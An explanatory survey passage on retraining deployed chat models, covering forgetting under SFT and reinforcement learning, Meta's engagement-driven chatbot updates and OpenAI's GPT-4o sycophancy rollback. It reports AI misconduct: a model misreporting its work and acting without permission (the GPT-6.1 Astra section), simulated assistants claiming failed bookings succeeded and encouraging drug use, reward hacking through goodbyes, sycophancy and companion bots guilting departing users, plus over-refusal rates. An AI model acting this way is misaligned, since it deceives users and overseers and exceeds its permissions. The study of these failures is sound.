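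One experiment compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning on simple probability curves, with one peak for the old skill and another for the new one. When the trained model could form only one peak, SFT forgot slightly less. Its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64, compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. When the model had two peaks, as a model with many skills presumably does, SFT shifted probability away from the old peak, and the overlap fell by 0.12. Reinforcement learning moved the second peak to its target and left the old one largely intact. But when the second peak started further from its target, reinforcement learning began to forget as well.

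Reinforcement learning can't avoid a large change to the model when the old model rarely gives acceptable answers, as can happen when correcting deeply learned behaviour. If *p* is the share of the old model's answers that are acceptable, the smallest possible divergence for an always-correct policy is ln(1/*p*). This is 0.92 nats when *p* is 0.4, and 6.9 nats when the old model corrects a false claim only once in a thousand answers.

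### Retaining a sequence of preferences

In the three studies, answers were either right or wrong. Preferences are less clear-cut, and a company may collect a new set after every round of complaints. Retraining on all the data each time is the most direct way to keep the old preferences, but it takes more computation with every round and requires the company to store everything. *COPR* (2024) and *LifeAlign*, neither of which uses reinforcement learning, try to get the same result from the new data and a small sample of the old.

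COPR starts from recorded answers that people have ranked. It gives each answer a score, *s*, that rises in equal steps from the worst to the best, and works out how the ideal policy would divide its probability among them:

$$P^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\exp(s(y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{old}}(y')\,\exp(s(y')/\beta)}$$

This is the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective, restricted to the recorded answers. As before, a smaller β gives the scores more influence. Training moves the model's shares towards these targets and also trains the model to imitate the best-ranked answer directly. DPO has no such targets to stop at and tends to keep widening the gap between the better and the worse answer, which is risky when it trains repeatedly on the same few old examples.

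To retain earlier preferences, COPR stores 5% of the data from each round with the target shares. At the start of a new round, it measures the model's distance from each old target and uses that distance as a limit. The weight on the penalty rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. This weight corresponds to λ in the survey's formula for continual alignment, except that COPR adjusts it during training. The method's formula measures KL(trained‖target), but the paper's sample code computes KL(target‖trained).

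LifeAlign trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with a modified DPO loss:

$$L = -(1-q)^2\,\ln q$$

Here *q* is the probability, according to the model being trained, that the better answer wins. Ordinary DPO uses only −ln *q*. The extra factor is 0.81 when *q* is 0.1 and 0.01 when *q* is 0.9, so pairs the model has already learned hardly affect the weights. LifeAlign also keeps a fixed-size store of old pairs and mixes them into each new round.

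After each round, LifeAlign removes the weakest directions of the weight change as noise, then splits the rest into a part that overlaps with earlier rounds' changes and a part at right angles to them. It halves the overlapping part before adding the change to the model. If an earlier round moved the weights along (1, 0) and the new change is (4, 3), the model receives (2, 3). This protects the earlier change if the new one would undo it, but also weakens a new change that would reinforce it, because the method halves the overlap in both cases.

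The COPR experiments used a Llama model with 7 billion weights and three tasks: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The LifeAlign experiments used a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights and six tasks, including two on harmlessness and safety. The table gives the average score after the last task, on a different scale in each row.

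| Method | Its own score | DPO with stored examples | Retraining on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPR, three tasks (out of 1) | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| LifeAlign, six tasks (out of 100) | 37.67 | 32.22 | 38.00 |

COPR and LifeAlign both score close to models retrained on all the data. COPR was compared with full RLHF, whose scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. LifeAlign was compared with a model trained with SFT and DPO on all six datasets together.

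COPR forgot slightly more than DPO with stored examples, with an average fall from a task's best score of 0.029 compared with 0.024. It still had the higher final average because it had learned more to begin with. Without its penalty, COPR's average fall was 0.054. One task order raised COPR's forgetting to 0.049.

With LifeAlign, scores on earlier tasks rose by an average of 0.91 points as the model learned later ones, while they fell by 4.46 points with a simpler method that used only stored examples. LifeAlign's lead was smaller on another model, Mistral, where an automatic judge gave it 60.08 and the simpler method 59.42.

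LifeAlign also tested CPPO, a reinforcement learning method designed for continual RLHF. CPPO finished with a score of 25.89, and its scores on earlier tasks fell by 8.40 points. LifeAlign used its own reimplementation of CPPO and started its baselines with SFT, which could have caused much of the loss, so this result may not contradict the three studies. A direct test would run GRPO on the same sequence of preferences, with and without stored examples.

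COPR and LifeAlign both learn from fixed answers, which the three studies identify as a source of forgetting. To compensate, they use stored examples and explicitly limit how much the model changes. On-policy training seems to need less of this protection, but it needs a reward for every new answer. The cheaper approach depends on whether a company has a trustworthy reward or a good archive of ranked answers.

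### Skills, values and refusals

These experiments provide much more evidence about whether a model keeps its abilities than about whether it still behaves as its developers want. None of the tests that Shenfeld and colleagues used for old skills measures refusals. The closest is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Lai and colleagues tested knowledge and object hallucination.

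Chen and colleagues did include two safety datasets, but their main results average these with skills tests. After training on general knowledge, the average covers five tests, and they report a loss of 0.2 points for GRPO on the larger Qwen. A fall of five points on one safety test and a rise of one point on each of the other four would produce the same figure. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average wouldn't show it if it had. Refusals should be scored separately, because better arithmetic doesn't make up for an assistant starting to give out account details.

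COPR and LifeAlign train models on harmlessness, so they come closer to testing values. COPR's main comparison uses a single automatic preference score that combines helpfulness and harmlessness. LifeAlign averages an automatic judge's score with two measures of word overlap with a reference answer. Word overlap is a poor test of safety because a refusal worded differently from the reference scores badly, and a harmful answer that shares many words with it can score well.

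The experiments also differ from deployment in the kind of reward they use. A program can check an arithmetic answer almost perfectly, but a developer who wants friendlier or less flattering replies usually has to train a reward model, which the policy may learn to exploit. Low forgetting in puzzle experiments therefore doesn't show that a model trained on such a reward would keep its other good behaviours.

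Retention can also be the wrong goal. Lai and colleagues point out that a method that preserves a model's behaviour may also preserve its biases and unsafe abilities. In the refund example, the closest correct policy keeps three blunt corrections for every friendly one, because the old model produced them in that ratio and the reward didn't distinguish between them. COPR would likewise preserve any stored rankings that favoured agreeing with customers, so the support company would have to delete them before training.

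## Meta's chat models retrained on user reactions

In the controlled experiments, a program could check whether an answer was correct. People chatting with an assistant rarely give such clear feedback, but some react to its messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used those reactions as a reward. They worked on the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a message to add a heart. About 0.1% of messages get one.

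### Predicting which answers get a heart

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. This is weaker support than it sounds, because ten points is a hundred times the average share of messages with a heart, and the largest increase in the experiment was 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02% by the same formula.

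To turn hearts into a reward, the researchers collected a million responses, 100,000 of which had a heart, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict which ones did. Given one response with a heart and one without, this reward model scores the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. A missing heart is hard to interpret, since the user may have disliked the response or may never react to anything.

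The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped with refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to preserve them. For the support assistant, the trouble with judging truth would be more serious, because a warm message agreeing that refunds are open for 90 days could easily outscore a correction.

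The support company would also struggle to collect enough data. If its users left heart reactions as often as Meta's users did, it would get ten hearts a day from 10,000 messages and need about 27 years to collect 100,000.

### Adding hearts to the other rewards

Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on three tasks together: helpfulness, safety and heart reactions. Each task had its own prompts and its own reward model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. This is close to SFT on the model's own fresh answers, the method that needed less compute in the controlled experiments.

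Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, and only the weight on hearts changed. The researchers then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. The rates of heart reactions below come from that test, and the helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
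| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only 280 more hearts per million messages. The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can give many hearts. The 28% gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

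Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. The differences in score are easier to interpret, since the helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers. If the scores are on their original scale, a gap of 0.07 corresponds to experts preferring the version without the heart reward about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 to about 56%. The lower weight reduced the loss of helpfulness, but safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights.

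Most of the visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Heart reactions increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

### The habit of saying goodbye

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the language model increased its reward by adding affectionate farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" At a heart weight of 0.3, it answered several turns of gibberish with one goodbye after another.

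The researchers report visible reward hacking only at that weight. But most of the increase in "bye" had already appeared at a weight of 0.1, and in one sample answer the 0.1 version replied to a greeting by saying it was nice chatting. Responses from both versions also contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. A support assistant that behaved this way might say goodbye before getting an order number.

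The farewells can't explain much of the gain in hearts, though. Even if saying "bye" doubled an answer's chance of getting a heart, the increase in answers containing it, from 0.72% to 2.8%, would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. The rest must come from other changes, and the warmer tone is the obvious candidate.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and comparing the results. They also suggested rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness, which should allow a farewell when the user is leaving but discourage one in reply to "hello". They left this idea for future work.

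### What one update costs

One round of training used 256 H100 graphics processors for one to two days, or 6,144 to 12,288 processor-hours. If all three versions took the same time, the comparison above used about 18,000 to 37,000 processor-hours, not counting the reward models.

Generating answers takes much of the computation. Training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. If each example was one prompt with four answers, the 70-billion-weight model generated about 5 million answers in one run. A ROME edit to a much smaller model takes a few seconds on one processor, but ROME couldn't have made the chatbot more cheerful in every kind of conversation.

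### One cycle of CharacterFlywheel

Meta described a longer-running process, CharacterFlywheel, in March 2026. It produces the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the team made seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by the following spring. After the launch, new versions came out every three to six weeks, compared with Cursor's five-hour cycle for its coding model.

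One cycle has six steps:

1. **Select conversations.** The team samples chats from users and from internal testers, and filters out unsafe material and details that could identify someone.
2. **Train reward models.** Annotators choose the more engaging of two answers, and the reward models learn to predict their choices.
3. **Run SFT.** For each prompt, the team picks the most suitable model from a pool that includes 405-billion-weight models Meta doesn't deploy, and that model writes several answers. The best answer becomes training data if its score is high enough. The team adds safety examples, tool use and some of Llama's original training data, which helps to preserve general abilities.
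4. **Patch with DPO.** A small set of preference pairs deals with urgent problems of safety and style.
5. **Run online reinforcement learning.** The model writes new answers to recent prompts and trains on their scores.
6. **Test.** The team checks the new version on benchmarks and with the reward models, then runs a week-long A/B test against the current version, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

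The reward models need frequent retraining. In November 2024, the current model predicted annotators' choices in live chats with 62.8% accuracy on its newest data. Its accuracy fell to 54.6% on the next batch, collected by late December, where chance would give 50%. Retraining with that batch raised accuracy on it to 66.9% without lowering accuracy on older batches. The team attributes this stability to keeping its instructions to annotators nearly constant. A support company that changed its policy would have to change those instructions, so judgements collected before and after the change might conflict.

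Fresh prompts also mattered. In an A/B test, active users used a model 10.6% more when its reinforcement learning drew on conversations with the latest model rather than earlier ones. This agrees with the controlled experiments on the value of on-policy data, although here the prompts were fresh as well as the answers.

For reinforcement learning, the team prefers prompts on which the model's answers vary widely in score. It first considered prompts with low average scores, but long conversations score low regardless of quality, and this method selected four times too many role-playing and romantic chats.

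Some faults need targeted data. The characters often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, partly because the reward model favoured English. The team collected examples of the failure for SFT and DPO, and gathered extra preference pairs to correct the reward model. Failures on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. If the team had fixed only the language model, the next round of reinforcement learning might have brought the fault back.

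The team also trained models to predict thumbs-up ratings and whether a user would continue the conversation, but decided against using these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common, and the team connects this bias with the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Users also rated final answers but not the useful clarifying questions that came before them. CharacterFlywheel therefore uses the predictions only to help rank answers in step 3. They can still favour a flattering answer there, but they can't push the model towards ever more flattering answers within a single run. Han and colleagues took that risk when they used hearts as a reward, which led to the goodbyes.

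### Seven gains out of eight

The team measures the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all. Depth can be misleading on its own. For example, if five people send 20 messages each and five send two each, the average is 11. If a new version drives away the five light users, depth rises to 20 even though the total number of messages falls.

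The table shows the change in each measure for the eight versions deployed after the launch. The last two columns give the reward-model win rate, which is how often a reward model scored the new version's answer above the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
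| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta says that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. This is true of each measure separately, since all but version 8 raised breadth and all but version 12 raised depth. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 showed gains on both measures that are hard to explain by chance.

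Some of the gains came from image features rather than better conversation. Version 9 introduced image generation, and Meta credits that feature with the version's entire 1.7% gain in breadth. Version 10 began adding images without being asked, and Meta calls this the main reason for its improvement. The later gains are better evidence that the training process works, though a week is too short to show whether people merely enjoyed a change.

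### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any update, 70.7%, when the reward model scored it on user traffic. Its win rate on internal traffic was only 43.7%, so the reward model usually scored version 11 higher there. Depth fell by 2.9% with real users, and breadth hardly changed.

The team attributes this to reinforcement learning, which pushed the model towards unusual answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a general pattern in which the reward model's score keeps rising as training continues, while people's actual preference for the answers rises at first and then often falls. Meta kept its test conversations separate from its training conversations, which prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the test but doesn't help when the reward model makes the same mistakes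 on both.

Reward models had also overstated progress before the launch. Human judges preferred each new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model's win rates for the same updates were 53.6% to 57.6%.

After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Meta says it kept versions 13 to 15 within this limit, but by its own figures version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic, along with the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well.

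The 65% limit is therefore weakly supported, since it would have ruled out two of the best updates to avoid one bad one. The gap is a more convincing warning sign, because it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. But both rules are based on a single failure, and another team would need to set limits for its own reward models.

Retraining the reward model in every cycle should make it harder to exploit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a large reward model to simulate human judges. The smaller reward models used in training became more reliable over four rounds, particularly when they learned from data from all rounds together, as Meta's do. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every design they tried, and for most methods the gains faded after the third. The language model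 had only 410 million weights, so the number of useful rounds may be quite different for Meta. The experiment suggests that retraining reduces the problem without removing it, and version 12 failed after nearly a year of retraining.

### Skills, refusals and style

Training for engagement weakened some of the model's other abilities. The table compares Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 model of the same size with version 7, the last before the public launch, and version 14, the last with published benchmark scores.

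| Test | Llama 3, 70 billion | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 87.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

General knowledge recovered fully and competition mathematics partly, but programming kept getting worse. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a social chatbot but would be a poor one for a general assistant. Averaging the five scores would hide the decline in programming.

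The model became better at staying in character, as violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Over the same versions, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 47.3% to 63.0%. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 19.6% in version 1 to 14.6% in version 15 on internal prompts. On user prompts, Meta's detailed results show a fall from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15, while its summary describes a fall from over 20% to under 5%. Refusals fell in both accounts, but the actual rate is unclear. The detailed results include no rate of harmful answers, so they don't show whether the model became more willing to answer requests it should refuse.

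Some style changes don't come from the reward. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. The team concluded that the model was imitating emojis in the earlier turns of its training conversations, and began removing them from those turns as well.

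### Is engagement a measure of alignment?

Engagement has an advantage over a reward model's score because it records what users do. Without the A/B test, version 12 would have looked like a success. But engagement counts use whether or not that use helps people. A customer who gets the right refund date in one message and leaves has been well served, yet adds less to depth than one who has to ask five times.

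Heavy use of a companion chatbot may even be a bad sign. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less interaction with other people. It argues that a pattern of use can be harmful even when no single exchange is, and no test of individual answers would detect that. This finding doesn't establish how much of the harm the chatbots cause, since lonely people may also seek them out more. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and Varela Castro, 2025) hypothesizes that misaligned training objectives are one possible cause of harm.

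Training on heart reactions taught Meta's chatbot to end conversations too early. Rewarding longer conversations could have the opposite effect and teach a model to keep people from leaving, as some companion apps already try to do. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers sent farewell messages to chatbots on six platforms and classified 1,200 replies. Some replies suggested that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, and others ignored the farewell and carried on. The replies alone don't show whether training on engagement produced them.

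An average can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users who couldn't see the error gave the assistant good ratings. In therapy-like chats, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use when the user would reward it. It did so even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and behaved normally with the rest.

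These models often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data during training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the test scores, which could give developers false confidence. Vulnerable users were probably easier to recognise in the simulation than in real life, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent. Still, a company that looked only at average engagement would be unlikely to notice harm to one user in fifty.

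A romantic chat with a 15-year-old would raise breadth and depth just as any other chat would, so somebody has to set limits separately. According to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors following reports of problematic chats*, an internal document showed in 2025 that company guidelines had allowed chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. Meta then changed the rules, and later announced a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters. The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* reports that the announcement came the week before a trial over alleged harm to children from Meta's apps. Neither article links these problems to CharacterFlywheel.

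Better measures are available, but they are slower. *Position* (2026) proposes asking volunteers about their well-being days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires, and rerunning the same test conversations after each update to see whether the model agrees or pushes back more than before. The support company could similarly check a week later whether the customer's refund had gone through. This check would be too slow to score millions of answers in training, but the company could use it to decide whether to keep an update.

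Almost all the evidence on the two projects comes from Meta, which has a commercial interest in engagement. Meta withheld the scale of some results, and outsiders can't repeat an A/B test on its users. Its account is more credible because it reported the goodbyes and the failure of version 12. It also acknowledges that the model updates did not cause all of the cumulative growth in engagement.

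## OpenAI's ChatGPT updates and the GPT-4o rollback

Meta kept thumbs-up ratings out of its reinforcement learning rewards, partly because they can favour flattery. OpenAI used them in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update, why it went ahead with the launch and how it rolled the update back. The post gives no reward weights or test scores, so outsiders can't check its explanation of what made the model sycophantic.

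### How the changes combined

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. To make an update, it often tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them in a single model. Training starts with SFT on good answers written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, with several rewards at once. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

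The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Suppose, for example, that the support company scores two replies to the customer who thinks refunds are available for 90 days, one correcting the customer and one agreeing. The main reward scores the correction higher. The company then tries two more rewards, one for predicted thumbs-up ratings and one for sounding personal, and each scores the agreeing reply 0.4 higher than the correction.

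| Rewards in use | Correction | Agreement | Correction's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Main and thumbs | 1.3 | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| Main and personal tone | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| All three | 1.6 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The correction still scores higher with either addition alone, but the agreeing reply scores higher with both, even though the main reward is unchanged. A team that tested each addition separately and checked only which reply scored higher would miss this problem.

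However, the assistant would become more sycophantic well before the order reversed. Suppose it gives each reply half the time before training, and β is 0.2 in the reinforcement learning objective. The best policy then corrects the customer 95% of the time with the main reward alone, 73% with either addition and 27% with both. A test that counted how often the assistant endorsed false claims would therefore have shown a problem with each addition alone.

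OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which is compatible with the later account. The two statements differ slightly on whether the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new. The first describes such ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second calls them an additional reward introduced by this update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI hadn't used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

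Neither statement reports testing a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Why testing didn't stop the launch

Before a launch, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of prompts, which it calls offline evaluations. These cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the April model did well on them. None of the tests in the launch process tracked sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they would probably have missed a model flattering someone who asked for an honest opinion.

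OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good thumbs ratings, so good ratings in the A/B test were weak evidence that it had become more helpful.

Expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the testers didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against favourable numbers and launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision, and Willison considers it the biggest mistake of the episode.

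A company that cancelled every update that felt slightly off to someone would release very few, so it's easier to side with the testers in hindsight than it would have been at the time. It would be more practical to find out what bothered the testers and test for it. The support company could do this in an afternoon by giving the old and new assistants 100 false claims and 100 true ones, and counting how often each assistant agreed.

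OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also planned an early test phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. Sycophancy tests may still miss the worst cases, as standard ones often did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

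### The prompt change and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

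OpenAI says it changed the prompt to remove much of the harm quickly. This was the fastest repair, but it left the new weights in place. The rollback removed those weights, along with any benefit from the fresher data.

OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced, but its staff had worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update. The rollback also could not undo past conversations. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a fault in the default model could affect many of them in five days.

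Later in 2025, OpenAI tried another repair that didn't require retraining. In a message quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explains that the system may switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics, deciding separately for each message. Such routing can protect users of an older model without changing that model, much as ToxEdit sends only harmful-looking requests through its edited matrix. If the system fails to detect a user's distress, however, the older model still answers.

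### Retraining for conversations about distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The update covered three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI compared the new model with the GPT-5 version of 15 August, seven weeks earlier, so this update took far longer than the prompt change or rollback. Clinicians had spent even longer, several months, preparing for it.

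OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the process. The company first mapped the kinds of possible harm and wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses. It reviewed its definitions and policies with outside experts, trained the model further and measured the results. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the model's answers or gave advice. OpenAI doesn't specify how much of the training was SFT and how much was reinforcement learning.

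The first two columns of figures show how much less often the model gave responses that fell short of OpenAI's guides or that clinicians judged undesirable. The last column shows the share of responses that passed an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Area | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% |
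| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% |

On the automated test, failures fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, more in every area than in the clinicians' ratings. The two sets of results aren't exactly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test used the previous GPT-5 as its baseline. The automated test also scores answers against the same guides that OpenAI used to teach the model, so it may overstate how much better the answers seem to a clinician. The clinicians' ratings are limited too, because they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

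The figures for live traffic are hard to measure because these conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector found every such message and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, about ten of every eleven flagged messages would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably.

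OpenAI's post gives no before-and-after results for ordinary conversations, so readers can't tell whether ChatGPT became too cautious, for example by suggesting a crisis line to a user who is probably just complaining about a bad day at work. In 2026, OpenAI did report a comparison of everyday chats for a feature called safety summaries, part of its work on risks that only become clear over time. Answers were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference.

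### The goblin habit

A reward can change a model's behaviour well outside the setting where developers apply it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a mostly harmless example. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, typically in metaphors.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which partly explained the difference.

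OpenAI then compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with goblins or gremlins higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt as in answers with it.

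OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning made the creatures more common, some of the model's answers then became examples for SFT, and SFT reinforced the habit. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics.

There is fairly direct evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins, but weaker evidence that it caused their spread to other settings, because something else in training could have raised both rates. Training a model without the Nerdy reward would have tested this better, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. Even so, if the support company rewarded jokes in its sales chat, for example, it should check whether the assistant had also started joking with people reporting stolen accounts.

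OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex to suppress them, and was still relying on that instruction five months after first measuring the habit.

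### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld after testing

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for ChatGPT and Codex in October, after the model did badly on alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows people's intentions. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done. The model also carried out tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

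The same model was also better at finishing tasks without stopping early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two changes may well be connected, although OpenAI hadn't established the cause. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks can teach it to work around missing permissions as well as technical errors. If the support company rewarded its assistant for resolving refund requests, the assistant might learn to issue refunds that a manager should have approved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

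This time, behaviour tests stopped a launch, as OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o rollback. The press reports give no scores, so it's impossible to tell how far the model fell short or whether the April 2025 update would have failed by the same standard.

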